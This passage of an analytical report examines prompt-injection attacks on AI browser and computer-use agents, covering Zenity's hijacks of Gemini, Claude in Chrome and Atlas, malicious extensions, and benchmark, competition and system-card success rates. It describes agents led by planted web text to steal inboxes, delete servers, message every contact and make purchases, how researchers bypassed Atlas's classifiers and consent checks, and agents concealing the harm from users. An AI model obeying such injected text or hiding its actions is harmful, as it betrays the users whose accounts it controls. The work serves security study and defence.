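| Gemini in Chrome (Google) | Delete the user's cloud servers, give an outsider control of the computer | Patched everything reported and paid a $1,000 reward |
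| Edge with Copilot (Microsoft) | Leak the browsing history, corrupt a database | None reported separately |

SC Media, which covered the talk, says Google was the only one of the five to patch every flaw. The others replied that they could not reproduce a flaw, had seen it before, or did not think it worth fixing. SC Media also says Chrome was the only browser that did well, partly because the researchers couldn't get Gemini to interfere with local files. That is hard to reconcile with Zenity's own overview, in which Gemini gave an attacker a command line on the user's machine through Jupyter, a programming tool.

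That attack and two others in the study went through localhost, the address a computer uses to reach services running on itself. Programming tools and databases often accept any request from localhost, on the assumption that it comes from the machine's owner. The attack therefore affects only people who run such software, typically developers. On their computers, a hijacked browser agent can do as much damage as a desktop agent with a command line.

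Another technique in the study left false entries in the browser's history. An agent that later consulted the history treated them as facts about its user, and they remained until someone cleared the history by hand. Zenity says this technique led Gemini to delete the cloud servers and Atlas to add an outsider to the private repository. Chu found no benchmark that tests for such delayed effects, where the agent may act long after the page that planted the entry was closed.

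In the study's most thorough attack, described in Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, a user asks Claude to summarize recent emails, one of which comes from the attacker. Claude's extension includes a tool that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, in the open page. The email got Claude to run the attacker's code with this tool. The browser treated the code as part of the page, so the same-origin policy gave it full access. The code copied the inbox and sent it to the attacker's server. In another version, it gave the attacker's account editing rights to every file in the user's Google Drive, which would remain even if the user changed their password.

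The researchers then used the inbox to get into other accounts. They requested a login code or password reset for the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts, and the script running in Gmail forwarded each message as it arrived. For Slack, a second copy of Claude, under the attacker's control, filled in the login form.

Zenity describes its attacks as needing no clicks, and CTech, an Israeli news site, repeated the claim. In the email and calendar attacks, the user doesn't have to click on anything malicious but does have to give the agent a task. In the Google Drive attack, if Claude was in the mode where it asks before acting, the user also had to approve a reasonable-looking plan that included access to Drive.

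Anthropic received the first report on 27 December 2025 and closed it a month later as "informative", a label for reports that a company accepts as information but won't treat as flaws to fix. It said the second report, sent on 12 January, was ineligible for its disclosure programme. Zenity Labs says the weaknesses were still present when it published. Anthropic tells developers that Claude sometimes obeys hostile text, so it may regard a new example as a known limitation. But Anthropic chose to include a tool that lets the model run code inside a user's Gmail page, and it could restrict that tool without first solving prompt injection.

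Zenity sells software that monitors agents, and its overview of the study ends by offering a demonstration of that software. The accounts also describe successful attacks but give no failure rates. However, some of the companies with an interest in disputing the findings accepted the most important ones. Perplexity reproduced the file theft and rated it critical, and Google paid for the reports it received.

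### A newsletter sign-up that messaged every contact

The researchers considered Atlas the best defended of the five. It could not open local files or localhost, and it used several classifiers (programs that flag pages or actions that look dangerous). Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes their attack on it from a comment on X.

The comment was under a popular post, where it could reach anyone whose agent read the thread. A user asked Atlas to sign them up for the newsletter mentioned in the post. The comment led Atlas to a website the researchers had designed to look related to the post. The site made signing up appear to require a few tasks first, including sending messages through WhatsApp Web.

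Atlas had four protections in the way:

- A classifier looked for malicious pages, and rejected the researchers' first attempt as a hacking demonstration.
- A second classifier looked for injected instructions.
- A third judged whether the user really wanted the agent to act on a sensitive site such as WhatsApp.
- The agent's standing instructions told it to ask the user before sending a message.

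The researchers got past all four protections by rewriting the page until the classifiers no longer flagged it and the agent concluded that it was in a test and already had the user's consent. Each protection depended on a model's judgment, and the attacker wrote much of the model's input. This is the intent collision described earlier, applied to each protection.

Atlas then opened WhatsApp Web, where the user was logged in, read the contact list and sent the researchers' message to everyone on it. A ribbon in the browser stayed red throughout, which meant Atlas still classed the site as sensitive. As with Comet's late warning, the system detected the danger but did not stop the attack. The attack did not have to break WhatsApp's encryption, because the messages came from the user's own session.

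According to Gulf News, the message asked each recipient to sign up for the newsletter too. The request would be more persuasive coming from a friend than from a stranger. If a recipient passed it to their own copy of Atlas, that agent could then message all of the recipient's contacts.

The published accounts cover only the first round of messages, so they don't show that the attack would have kept spreading. Suppose that a hijacked user has $c$ contacts, that a fraction $q$ of them give the message to a vulnerable agent, and that the attack then works with probability $p$. On average, each hijack leads to

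$$R = c\,q\,p$$

further hijacks, and the attack sustains itself only if $R$ is above 1. With 200 contacts and an attack that works half the time, more than 1% of the contacts would have to hand the message to such an agent. Gulf News calls adoption of AI browsers modest, so a chain reaction seems unlikely for now. It will become easier if these agents become common, and the people who open the link themselves are still exposed to ordinary phishing.

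### A purchase that a second agent completed

Zenity's other attack on Atlas began with the same kind of comment. Atlas put a tablet in the user's Amazon cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's, but it stopped at the final purchase button. The researchers spent a couple of days trying to get it to continue and failed, because OpenAI had put this limit in Atlas's code, where the model could not override it.

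Amazon's website has a shopping assistant, Rufus, which can order whatever is in the cart. The researchers had Atlas send Rufus a request to place the order, and Rufus did so, using the user's card. They did not have to attack Rufus, because the request looked like it came from a logged-in customer.

OpenAI's limit covered one way to buy something, but Amazon offered another. A stricter rule might forbid Atlas to cause a purchase by any means, but Atlas would then have to recognise every means on every website, including messages to chatbots. Amazon is better placed to prevent such purchases, because it could ask for a confirmation that an agent in the browser can't give, such as approval on the customer's phone. Zenity Labs' timeline lists a report to OpenAI but none to Amazon.

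Zenity Labs explains that the order in this attack was for the tablet and that Rufus misdescribed it. SC Media wrongly reports that Atlas convinced Rufus to swap a cheap item for an Xbox.

OpenAI received both findings on 11 January 2026. On 17 February it acknowledged "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments" and called the problem an active area of work. Zenity Labs says there is no patch, because the product's purpose is to read content and act on it. OpenAI told reporters in August that it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year and extended them to browsing in the ChatGPT app. Both companies can be right, since better classifiers may stop Zenity's particular page without removing the underlying weakness.

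By then OpenAI had announced that it would discontinue Atlas on 9 August, four days after the talk. The browser launched in October 2025, so it lasted about ten months, not the 20 that SC Media reported. Gulf News describes the closure as a separate decision, part of a move to a ChatGPT extension for Chrome and more browsing features in OpenAI's desktop app. These accounts don't suggest that Zenity's report caused the closure. The replacement products also act on logged-in websites, so closing Atlas doesn't remove the problem.

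### When the attacker is another extension

Browser extensions are small programs that add features to a browser. Chrome makes them request permission for sensitive access, such as reading the user's data on a particular site. A malicious extension that can send instructions to a browser agent doesn't need to request permission, because it can use the access the user has already given the agent.

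Researchers reported several attacks of this kind in 2026. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an extension could attack the Gemini panel in Chrome. Google fixed the flaw in early January, before Unit 42 published its findings.

In May, LayerX showed that a browser extension with no permissions could command Claude's extension. Claude's extension accepted orders from the claude.ai website without checking which code on that page had sent them. Any other extension that could put a script on the page could therefore act in the user's Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub accounts. According to CyberScoop, the researchers also removed labels on Claude's page that marked information as sensitive before asking Claude to share files with an outside server. This change to the page resembles the swapped buttons in *Visual Confused Deputy*.

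In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described a related flaw that the security company Manifold had found in Claude's extension. The extension offers nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. It did not check that a person had made the click, so another extension could forge it and have Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. Manifold rates the flaw high in severity, and critical for users who let Claude act without asking, because they then see no request they could refuse.

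Anthropic acknowledged Manifold's two reports the next day and later closed both as resolved. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that Anthropic had limited which requests the extension would accept but still did not check who sent them. Manifold says the same bypass worked eight releases later. Unlike prompt injection, this is an ordinary programming error with a known fix, so it is harder to see why it remains.

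*BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026), published on 22 September, reports an attack that affected the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome. The earlier flaws each concerned a single company's product, whereas BragJack suggests that agents from different companies place similar trust in the browser around them. The attack may not use the same method as the earlier ones, and the report describes what malicious extensions could do rather than a criminal campaign.

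As in Weizman's attack through Claude Dispatch, the victim must already have the malicious extension installed, which is a much bigger requirement than receiving an email. But people install extensions from strangers, and may feel safe with one that requests no permissions. If the extension can direct an agent that is logged in to the user's accounts, the permissions listed at installation no longer show what the extension can reach.

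## How often do attacks succeed in independent tests?

Researchers measure how often attacks succeed by running many of them under the same conditions and counting both successes and failures. The success rates they report for attacks on computer-use agents range from about 1% to more than 50%, partly because they count different things.

### What counts as success

The loosest definition of a successful attack only requires the agent to start on the attacker's goal, for instance by opening a settings page after reading an injected instruction to change a setting. A stricter definition requires the agent to achieve the goal, here by changing the setting. Some researchers also require the agent to complete the user's task in the same run, because a user whose task fails may investigate. Others require the agent to hide the harm, usually by not mentioning it in its final reply.

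Suppose that researchers make ten attempts at each of ten scenarios, 100 runs in all, and get these invented results:

| What counts as success | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts on the attacker's goal | 40 of 100 runs | 40% |
| The agent completes the attacker's goal | 20 of 100 runs | 20% |
| The agent completes the attacker's goal and the user's task | 15 of 100 runs | 15% |
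| The agent completes the attacker's goal and hides it from the user | 8 of 100 runs | 8% |
| The agent completes the attacker's goal and the user's task at least once in ten attempts | 4 of 10 scenarios | 40% |

The researchers could truthfully report an attack success rate of 8% or 40% for the same agent. The two 40% figures also measure different things. The one in the first row includes 20 runs in which the attacker got nothing. The one in the last row excludes those runs, but the attacker had ten attempts.

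The right definition of success depends on the reader's concern. The second row fits best for an attacker who only wants to destroy files. The first row is still a useful warning, because an agent that starts on the attacker's goal but fails partway may complete it once it runs on a better model.

Researchers also have to decide which runs to exclude. If the hypothetical agent failed 20 runs because it couldn't operate the page, those runs aren't evidence that it resisted the attack. Excluding them raises the completion rate from 20% to 25%.

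The measured success rate also depends on how runs are scored. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested command-line agents and scored their runs in two ways. Automatic checks for specific results, such as a changed file, gave an average success rate of 15.4%. The rate was 19.6% when a language model read the record of each run and judged whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions or decisions.

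### The test beds of 2025

Three benchmarks from 2025 extended injection tests to agents that operate a screen or a browser. WASP places human-written injections in parts of realistic websites that ordinary users can edit. It separately records whether the agent starts pursuing the attacker's goal and whether the agent completes it. In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu and colleagues summarise WASP's results as success rates of 16% to 86%, but don't say which of these outcomes they mean. This makes the range hard to use, and the agents it describes are old.

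OS-Harm, by Kuntz and colleagues, covers the operating system as well as the web. In their comparison of benchmarks, Dziemian and colleagues report that neither OS-Harm nor WASP requires an attack to stay hidden from the user.

*RedTeamCUA* (2025) adds isolated copies of websites to the simulated computer from OSWorld. An attack can therefore begin with a forum comment and end with a deleted file on the machine, without affecting real websites or users. A program then inspects the machine to check whether the harm occurred.

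RedTeamCUA's own attack is a fixed, hand-written text in which only the attacker's goal changes, and it has quickly become less effective against new models. When Xiong and colleagues ran it on 50 cases in 2026, it succeeded in eight against Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February, and in two against Claude Opus 4.8, released in May. It never succeeded against Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Two studies from 2026 tested agents against attackers who write new text, and both give reason to doubt that these low success rates mean developers have nearly solved the problem.

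### A competition with 464 attackers

The first is the Gray Swan competition, whose attackers were unusually well informed. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The results cover 37 of the 41 scenarios, including all eight computer-use scenarios. The researchers left out the other four, which came from a pilot round.

For these eight, the researchers built simple web pages, such as a booking system and a content moderation dashboard, and let participants write the text of an advertisement, a sidebar or a similar element. A program checked whether the agent clicked on the attacker's target or opened the attacker's address. In most of the competition's scenarios, a language model also checked that the agent's reply did not reveal the attack.

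In the competition reported by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks on computer-use agents succeeded in 3.13% of attempts. The rate was 1.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that called software tools directly (4.82%) and slightly less often against coding agents (2.51%). Dziemian and colleagues write that tool use was the most vulnerable setting for every model except Claude Opus 4.5, but Gemini was also an exception, with a rate of 8.9% for tool use and 16.2% for computer use. The competition had only eight computer-use scenarios, so the ranking of the three settings could easily change in another one.

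The low percentages are shares of all attempts, including first drafts. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and attempts they didn't submit count as failures. The 8,648 successes are about 3% of attempts but 13% of submissions.

The requirement that attacks stay hidden from the user also lowers the rates considerably. Across all three settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only roughly half of those also passed the check on its reply, so its overall rate is 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 has an overall rate of 0.5%, but it carried out the harmful action about four times as often, because only about a quarter of those actions passed the check. Some of the affected users would have seen a clue in the reply, though possibly too late to prevent the harm.

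Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The share of scenarios broken is probably a better guide to what a determined expert could do, while the share of attempts that succeed is closer to what a careless attacker would achieve. Successes kept growing roughly in proportion to attempts until the competition ended, so there is no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

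Dziemian and colleagues argue that even low attack success rates are a meaningful risk when agents process thousands of outside inputs a day. The risk depends on how many of those inputs are hostile, which a competition can't measure.

### Attacks that work on other models

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two more. Of these attacks, 2.5% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 53% against the open-weight model Qwen3 VL 235B. The success rate against Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two additional models, was 16%, much lower than against its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

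These rates are much higher than the competition's because every attack in the set had already succeeded against at least one model. The set also contains more attacks that worked on weaker models, with 344 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 for Claude Opus 4.5.

Those 44 attacks succeeded 44 to 81% of the time on every other model, while none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attack that breaks the most resistant model will therefore often work on the others, but an attacker who practises only on a weak model learns little about the strong ones. Developers also have reason to distrust benchmarks built from attacks on older or weaker models, because a strong model may pass them easily. The experiment pooled all three kinds of agent, so the figures may differ for computer use alone.

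An attack that worked once did not always work again on the same model. At least half of the repeats succeeded on the Claude and GPT models. The researchers could test each attack only once per model during the competition, so any single competition result is noisy.

### Limits of the competition

Two of the organisers' choices may have made attacks easier. First, they turned off the models' reasoning mode where they could, to be fair to models without one. Only Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept it. Reasoning may help a model detect an injection. The repeated attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without it, but one model is not much evidence. Second, the organisers asked developers to switch off any classifiers and filters that normally protect their models, so a finished product might resist attacks better than the models did in this test.

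The limit of a single turn, on the other hand, made attacks harder. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the results depend heavily on them. One participant's template, with small changes, produced 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. The results may reflect what a few dozen skilled people thought of in two or three weeks more than the limits of these models.

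The competition was also not fully independent. Gray Swan hosted it and wrote the paper with employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic, whose models had the lowest attack success rates, proposed the competition and made suggestions about its design. Participants saw the models under random names, so they are unlikely to have gone easier on any one company, and most models attracted a similar number of attackers.

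### An automated attacker with ten attempts

In the second study, Xiong and colleagues tested SIR, their automated attacker that learns from its failures, on the same 50 RedTeamCUA cases used to test the fixed text. The attacker's goals included deleting a file, stealing data and stopping a service. An attack counted as a success only if a program confirmed afterwards that the agent had both done the harm and finished the user's task.

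The headline comparison sets SIR's 24% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% on Gemini 3.5 Flash against 4% and 0% for RedTeamCUA's fixed text. The attempt budgets do not match. SIR had up to ten attempts per case, and the fixed text had one. The full results include some fairer comparisons:

| Attack | Attempts on the agent per case | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
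| Fixed text | 1 | 16% | 4% | 0% |
| StepJack | 1 | 10% | 12% | 14% |
| MUZZLE, adapted | Up to 10 | 14% | 8% | 6% |
| SIR without learning from failures | Up to 10 | 34% | 10% | 8% |
| SIR | Up to 10 | 54% | 24% | 28% |

Repeating the fixed text ten times might have produced some successes, because agents' responses vary from run to run. Xiong and colleagues argue otherwise, on the grounds that the text would have been identical each time.

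The last two rows are the best-controlled comparison in the study, since they differ only in whether the attacker could learn from failed attacks. Learning raised the success rate by 14 to 20 percentage points. The comparison with MUZZLE also gives both methods the same number of attempts, and SIR succeeded more often on all three agents. But Xiong and colleagues had to rebuild MUZZLE for a different kind of agent, and they removed its ability to choose where to plant the text, which is one of its main strengths.

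On Claude Opus 4.6, SIR's 27 successes took an average of 1.2 attempts each, so at least 21 must have come on the first try. That would be a success rate of at least 42% with one attempt per case, compared with 16% for the fixed text, although SIR's first tries benefited from lessons it applied from one case to the next. On Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, successes took around three attempts on average, so the extra attempts probably mattered more there.

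Xiong and colleagues also gave SIR a single attempt at each of 50 new cases built around a different user request. SIR kept the lessons it had already learned but could not learn more. It succeeded in 48% of cases on Claude Opus 4.6, 20% on Opus 4.8 and 26% on Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with 28%, 12% and 6% without the lessons. These results are better evidence that fixed attacks understate the risk than the headline comparison is, although this test did not include the fixed text.

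SIR's lessons from Claude Opus 4.6 helped less when applied to the other two models. Xiong and colleagues added two of these lessons, one at a time, and each led to two to five more successes in 50 cases. Those are too few to tell how much an attacker gains by practising on a different model.

### How far SIR's results reach

With 50 cases, the true rates could be quite different from the measured ones. The 95% confidence interval is 14% to 37% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 18% to 42% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so these results don't establish that either model is safer than the other.

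All 50 cases also combine an attacker's goal with one of only two user requests: setting up a browser extension or creating a shortcut for a command-line program. The new cases add a third request, to install a software package. For all three, the agent goes to a forum for technical instructions and then to the command line, where most of the successful desktop demonstrations also did their damage. The rates may therefore not apply to an agent that books flights or answers email.

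Success rates also vary widely with the attacker's goal. SIR stole data in 20% of the relevant cases on Claude Opus 4.6 and in 10% on each of the other two models. It deleted files in 50% of the relevant cases on Opus 4.6 and in 36% and 29% on the other two. Each model faced only ten data-theft cases, so 10% is a single success, but data theft was harder than deletion on all three models. This may be because the models treat sending files to an outside address as riskier than cleaning up a folder.

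Counting an attack as successful only if the agent also completes the user's task made little difference to SIR's success rates. Without that requirement, they would rise from 54% to 60% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 28% to 32% on Gemini, and stay at 24% on Opus 4.8. But StepJack's rate on Opus 4.6 would double from 10% to 20%. The agents completed the user's task in 94 to 98% of cases under SIR's attacks, so a completed task is no evidence that the attack failed.

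It is unclear how well protected Gemini was. Xiong and colleagues list prompt-injection detection among its defences, but they left the detector at its default setting, which they describe as opt-in. If that means developers have to turn it on, the detector was presumably off, and the 28% rate is for an agent without one of its main safeguards.

The attack cost little compared with the value of access to a company's files. Writing each injection cost about two cents, and one run of Claude Opus 4.8 through a case cost about $5, so an attacker could make ten practice attempts for a little over $50.

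### The same model in different software

A model's test results in one harness may not hold in another. In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran seven models in each of six open-source harnesses for browser agents. The harnesses came from four projects, two of which were tested in two versions. They also tested commercial computer-use agents from Anthropic and Google, each with its own model.

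WebTrap Farm, a test by Wu and colleagues, is unrelated to the WebTrap attack. Its 505 tasks cover harmful requests from users, injected text and deceptive web design. Code in each web page records what the agent clicks and types, so the researchers do not have to rely on the agent's own account. Every attack also has a harmless version that requires the same clicks. If an agent completes neither, the researchers attribute this to a lack of skill and exclude the case.

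The harnesses differed enormously on the 158 injection tasks:

| Harness | Success rate on injection tasks |
|---|---|
| SeeAct | 49.4% |
| Browser Use, reading screenshots | 40.6% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 39.8% |
| Browser Use, reading text | 35.4% |
| Agent-E | 25.2% |
| Skyvern 1.0 | 8.0% |
| Claude Computer Use (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 16.7% |
| Gemini Computer Use (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 14.3% |

The first six figures combine results from all seven models. When the same runs are grouped by model, success rates range only from 28% to 38%. For injected text, the harness therefore made more difference than the model, at least among these seven. The model mattered far more when the user was malicious, with success rates ranging from 3% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 58% for a small Qwen model. This is perhaps unsurprising, since developers have trained models to refuse such requests for years.

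Skyvern 2.0 completed more ordinary tasks than any other harness, but injections succeeded against it about five times as often as against the version it replaced. The ranking of models changed between harnesses. Across all three kinds of attack, GPT-4o, an older model, resisted 84% of attacks in Agent-E, where Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 75%. In Skyvern 2.0, GPT-4o resisted 43%.

The 36% that Wu and colleagues report for Claude Opus 4.5 on injection tasks measures something very different from the 0.5% in the Gray Swan competition. The competition counted every failed draft as an attempt and usually required the agent to hide the harm. Wu and colleagues used attack methods that earlier research had shown to work, left out cases where the agent lacked the skill, and did not require the agent to hide anything.

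The injection tasks also include pages with no injected text. For example, a form on one course-selection page asks for a credit card number that the task doesn't require, and the agent may simply fill it in. SeeAct took the unsafe action on 50.0% of the pages without injected text and 49.4% of the pages with it, so the injections apparently had no effect on it. An agent that fills in an unnecessary field is careless with its user's data but hasn't obeyed a planted instruction. The rates in the table are therefore better for comparing harnesses than for estimating how often injection works.

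### Which parts of the harness matter

Wu and colleagues changed individual parts of two harnesses while keeping GPT-4o as the model. They measured how often the changed stage stopped the attacks that reached it, using 100 tasks with either injected text or deceptive pages.

Agent-E passes the model only the parts of a page that seem relevant to the task, which may keep an injection from reaching the model. When the researchers let everything through, the share of attacks that stopped at this stage fell from 57% to 51%. This drop is in the expected direction but small for a test of this size.

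Reminding the model of the user's request had a larger effect. Skyvern 1.0 repeats the request whenever the model plans its next step, and removing this reminder lowered the share of attacks stopped at the planning stage from 71% to 54%. Agent-E divides the work between several model calls, and its planner saw another component's summary instead of the user's own words. If an injected step got into that summary, the planner could treat it as a legitimate instruction. Giving the planner the original request as well raised the share of attacks it stopped from 19% to 44%.

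But reminders do not always work. In one test of deceptive design, Skyvern 1.0 had to complete a job application that also asked for a credit card number. It correctly reminded itself not to give out sensitive information and at first left the field empty. But it failed to notice that the form had gone through, so it kept filling it in. Over several rounds, it went from treating the field as unsafe to treating it as irrelevant, then as necessary, and finally entered the number. The page did not change during these rounds, and the attacker needed only one attempt.

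## How well do the newest models resist, by their developers' own tests?

Outside researchers can normally test a model only after its release, so the first figures on a new model come from its developer. The developer publishes them in a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities and safety tests. In early 2026, VentureBeat singled out Anthropic as the developer that publishes success rates for prompt injection. Anthropic's system cards separate these rates by setting, number of attempts and safeguards, so readers can check what each number means.

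### Anthropic's results from November 2025 to July 2026

Anthropic uses Shade to test agents that operate a screen. Shade is an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, which hosted the competition described earlier. It combines search, machine learning and human ideas, and makes 200 attempts at each scenario. To test browser agents, Anthropic plants attack text in web pages, and a program checks whether the attack worked. In November 2025, a language model did the checking instead. Where the cards report results separately for reasoning mode on and off, the table gives the results with it on. Each cell gives the rate without safeguards first, then the rate with them.

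| Card | Model | Setting | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded (off / on) | Scenarios broken at least once (off / on) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Screen | 14 (inferred) | 200 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen, stronger attacker | 14 (inferred) | 200 | 17.8% / 9.7% | 78.6% / 57.1% |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Screen | 14 | 200 | 7.1% / 5.1% | 50.0% / 57.1% |
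| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Screen | 14 | 200 | 0.54% / 0.25% | 7.1% / 7.1% |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser | Not stated | 100 | 8.0% / 1.4% | Not stated |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Browser | 389 | 10 | 0.29% / 0.08% | 2.1% / 0.8% |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, new attacks | 129 | 10 | 31.5% / 0.5% | 62.8% / 3.9% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 129 | 10 | 3.7% / 0% | 8.5% / 0% |

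The safeguards also changed over this period. In most rows, they are programs that scan what the agent reads for injected instructions. The safeguard in the last row is "auto mode", which adds a second program that blocks dangerous actions. The February browser figure with safeguards comes from a run without reasoning.

Reasoning does not protect the models consistently. When Opus 4.8 ran without safeguards, attacks succeeded more often with reasoning than without it in the browser (31.5% against 17.8%), but less often in Anthropic's coding test (7.0% against 17.4%).

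### Why 200 attempts did not break everything

The February figures for Opus 4.6 look odd together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against an agent operating a screen. If every attempt had the same independent chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability

$$1-(1-0.178)^{10} \approx 86\%$$

and 200 attempts would be practically certain to succeed. Yet 200 attempts broke only 78.6% of the scenarios, fewer than the formula predicts for ten.

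The likely explanation is that some scenarios are easy to attack and others very hard. Write $p_i$ for the chance that one attempt succeeds in scenario $i$, and $\bar p$ for the average of these chances over $m$ scenarios. Then

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^n$$

The left side is the share of scenarios an attacker should break within $n$ attempts. It equals the right side only if all scenarios are equally vulnerable. The attacker gains less by trying again when successes are concentrated in fewer scenarios.

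The February card doesn't give the number of scenarios, but it was almost certainly 14, since 78.6% is 11/14, 57.1% is 8/14, and all twelve 200-attempt figures in the same table are multiples of 1/14. Anthropic confirms in the May card that its screen test had 14 scenarios by then, so one scenario changes the result by 7.1 percentage points.

On that reading, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in three scenarios, and attempts in the other eleven succeeded about 23% of the time on average. If those eleven were equally vulnerable, ten attempts at each scenario would succeed at least once in about 73% of all scenarios. If attempts succeeded almost every time in a few and almost never in the rest, the figure would be about 24%. The card doesn't give enough detail to tell which estimate is closer, but both are well below 86%.

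With safeguards, an attacker with 200 attempts broke eight scenarios instead of eleven. About 17% of attempts still succeeded in those eight, so the safeguards gave only modest protection there.

The "1 attempt" label in the earlier cards is also slightly misleading. The May card gives 7.14% as the success rate for one attempt against Opus 4.8, and the July card gives the same 7.14% as the share of all attempts that succeeded. So the figure averages early tries with later, refined ones, and an attacker's first try might succeed less often.

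The overall success rate of 0.54% against Opus 5 means about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts. All of them came in one of the 14 scenarios, where the attack worked roughly 7.5% of the time. A user whose task resembles that scenario faces a much higher risk than the overall rate, which is of little use to anyone who doesn't know which scenario it was.

Fourteen scenarios is also a small sample. If they were drawn at random from the tasks people give such agents, one broken scenario in 14 would be compatible with a true share of breakable tasks anywhere from about 1% to 31%. The 200 attempts per scenario make each result more precise but add no new kinds of task.

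### Which changes come from the tests

The largest jump in the table, from 0% to 78.6% of screen scenarios, came from a stronger attacker, not the newer model. In November 2025, Opus 4.5 with reasoning resisted every attack in the screen test. Anthropic concluded that the model had "fully saturated this benchmark" and promised stronger attackers. Three months later, Anthropic ran Gray Swan's stronger attacker on both Opus 4.5 and the new Opus 4.6. It broke both models in 78.6% of scenarios. With safeguards on, it still broke Opus 4.5 in 64.3%.

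The coding tests followed a similar pattern. In February, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 was 0%, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards. By May, Shade could no longer break Anthropic's latest models, so Gray Swan trained a stronger version of it against older models. The new version broke Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 scenarios. The increase is harder to attribute to the stronger attacker here, because the model also changed.

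The screen results also don't establish that Opus 4.8, at 7.1%, was safer than Opus 4.6, at 17.8%. The May test used an attacker that Anthropic had introduced with Opus 4.7, and no model appears in both the February and May results, so there is no basis for comparing the two rates.

News coverage can mix different tests in the same way. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers in an older Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 63% of cases within 100 attempts. Anthropic's February card gives 16.5% for the same model and number of attempts. The higher figure probably includes attacks by the user, such as attempts to talk the model out of its rules, while the lower one covers only text planted by outsiders. Gray Swan also corrected grading errors between the two reports.

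### Which changes come from the models

The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is much better established, because Anthropic ran both models on the same tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 repeats the May figures for Opus 4.8 beside the new ones. Without safeguards, the number of broken scenarios fell in all three settings, which a single lucky result would not explain: from 7 to 1 of 14 on the screen, from 81 to 11 of 129 in the browser, and from 23 to 13 of 40 in coding.

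Progress has not been steady, however. In the screen test, attacks succeeded in 0.46% of attempts against Opus 4.7, about the same as for Opus 5, but in 7.1% against Opus 4.8, which was released between them. Anthropic still preferred Opus 4.8 to Opus 4.7 overall, partly because it less often mistook harmless content for an attack. Such mistakes make an agent less useful for tasks like handling email, so there is a trade-off between resisting attacks and doing the work.

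Buyers also can't infer a model's resistance to injection from its capability or its place in the product range. Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to approved users, is broadly more capable than Opus 4.8, but without safeguards, attacks in the browser test succeeded against it 29.7% of the time, almost as often as against Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5, from Anthropic's mid-sized line, had the lowest rate, 0.93%.

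Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports that the model matched or improved on Fable 5 in every injection test. Some of this result may be due to Opus 4.8, which can answer instead when certain classifiers block a request to Fable 5.1. Anthropic tested the two models together because users get that combination.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

The best comparison between companies comes from a newer Gray Swan benchmark of indirect injection. It grew out of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe and has 28 new scenarios in coding, computer use and tool use. Gray Swan's partners included model developers and the British and American government testing institutes. Gray Swan kept 1,130 attacks from the participants' entries that worked well across several models.

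Anthropic's July card reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
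| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

The 2.0% for Opus 5 is an average chance of success, not the share of scenarios broken, since one broken scenario out of 28 would be 3.6%. Sol's results show the same clustering as the screen test. A single attempt against it succeeded 3.1% of the time, so 15 independent, equally promising attempts would have succeeded at least once about 38% of the time, compared with the observed 20%.

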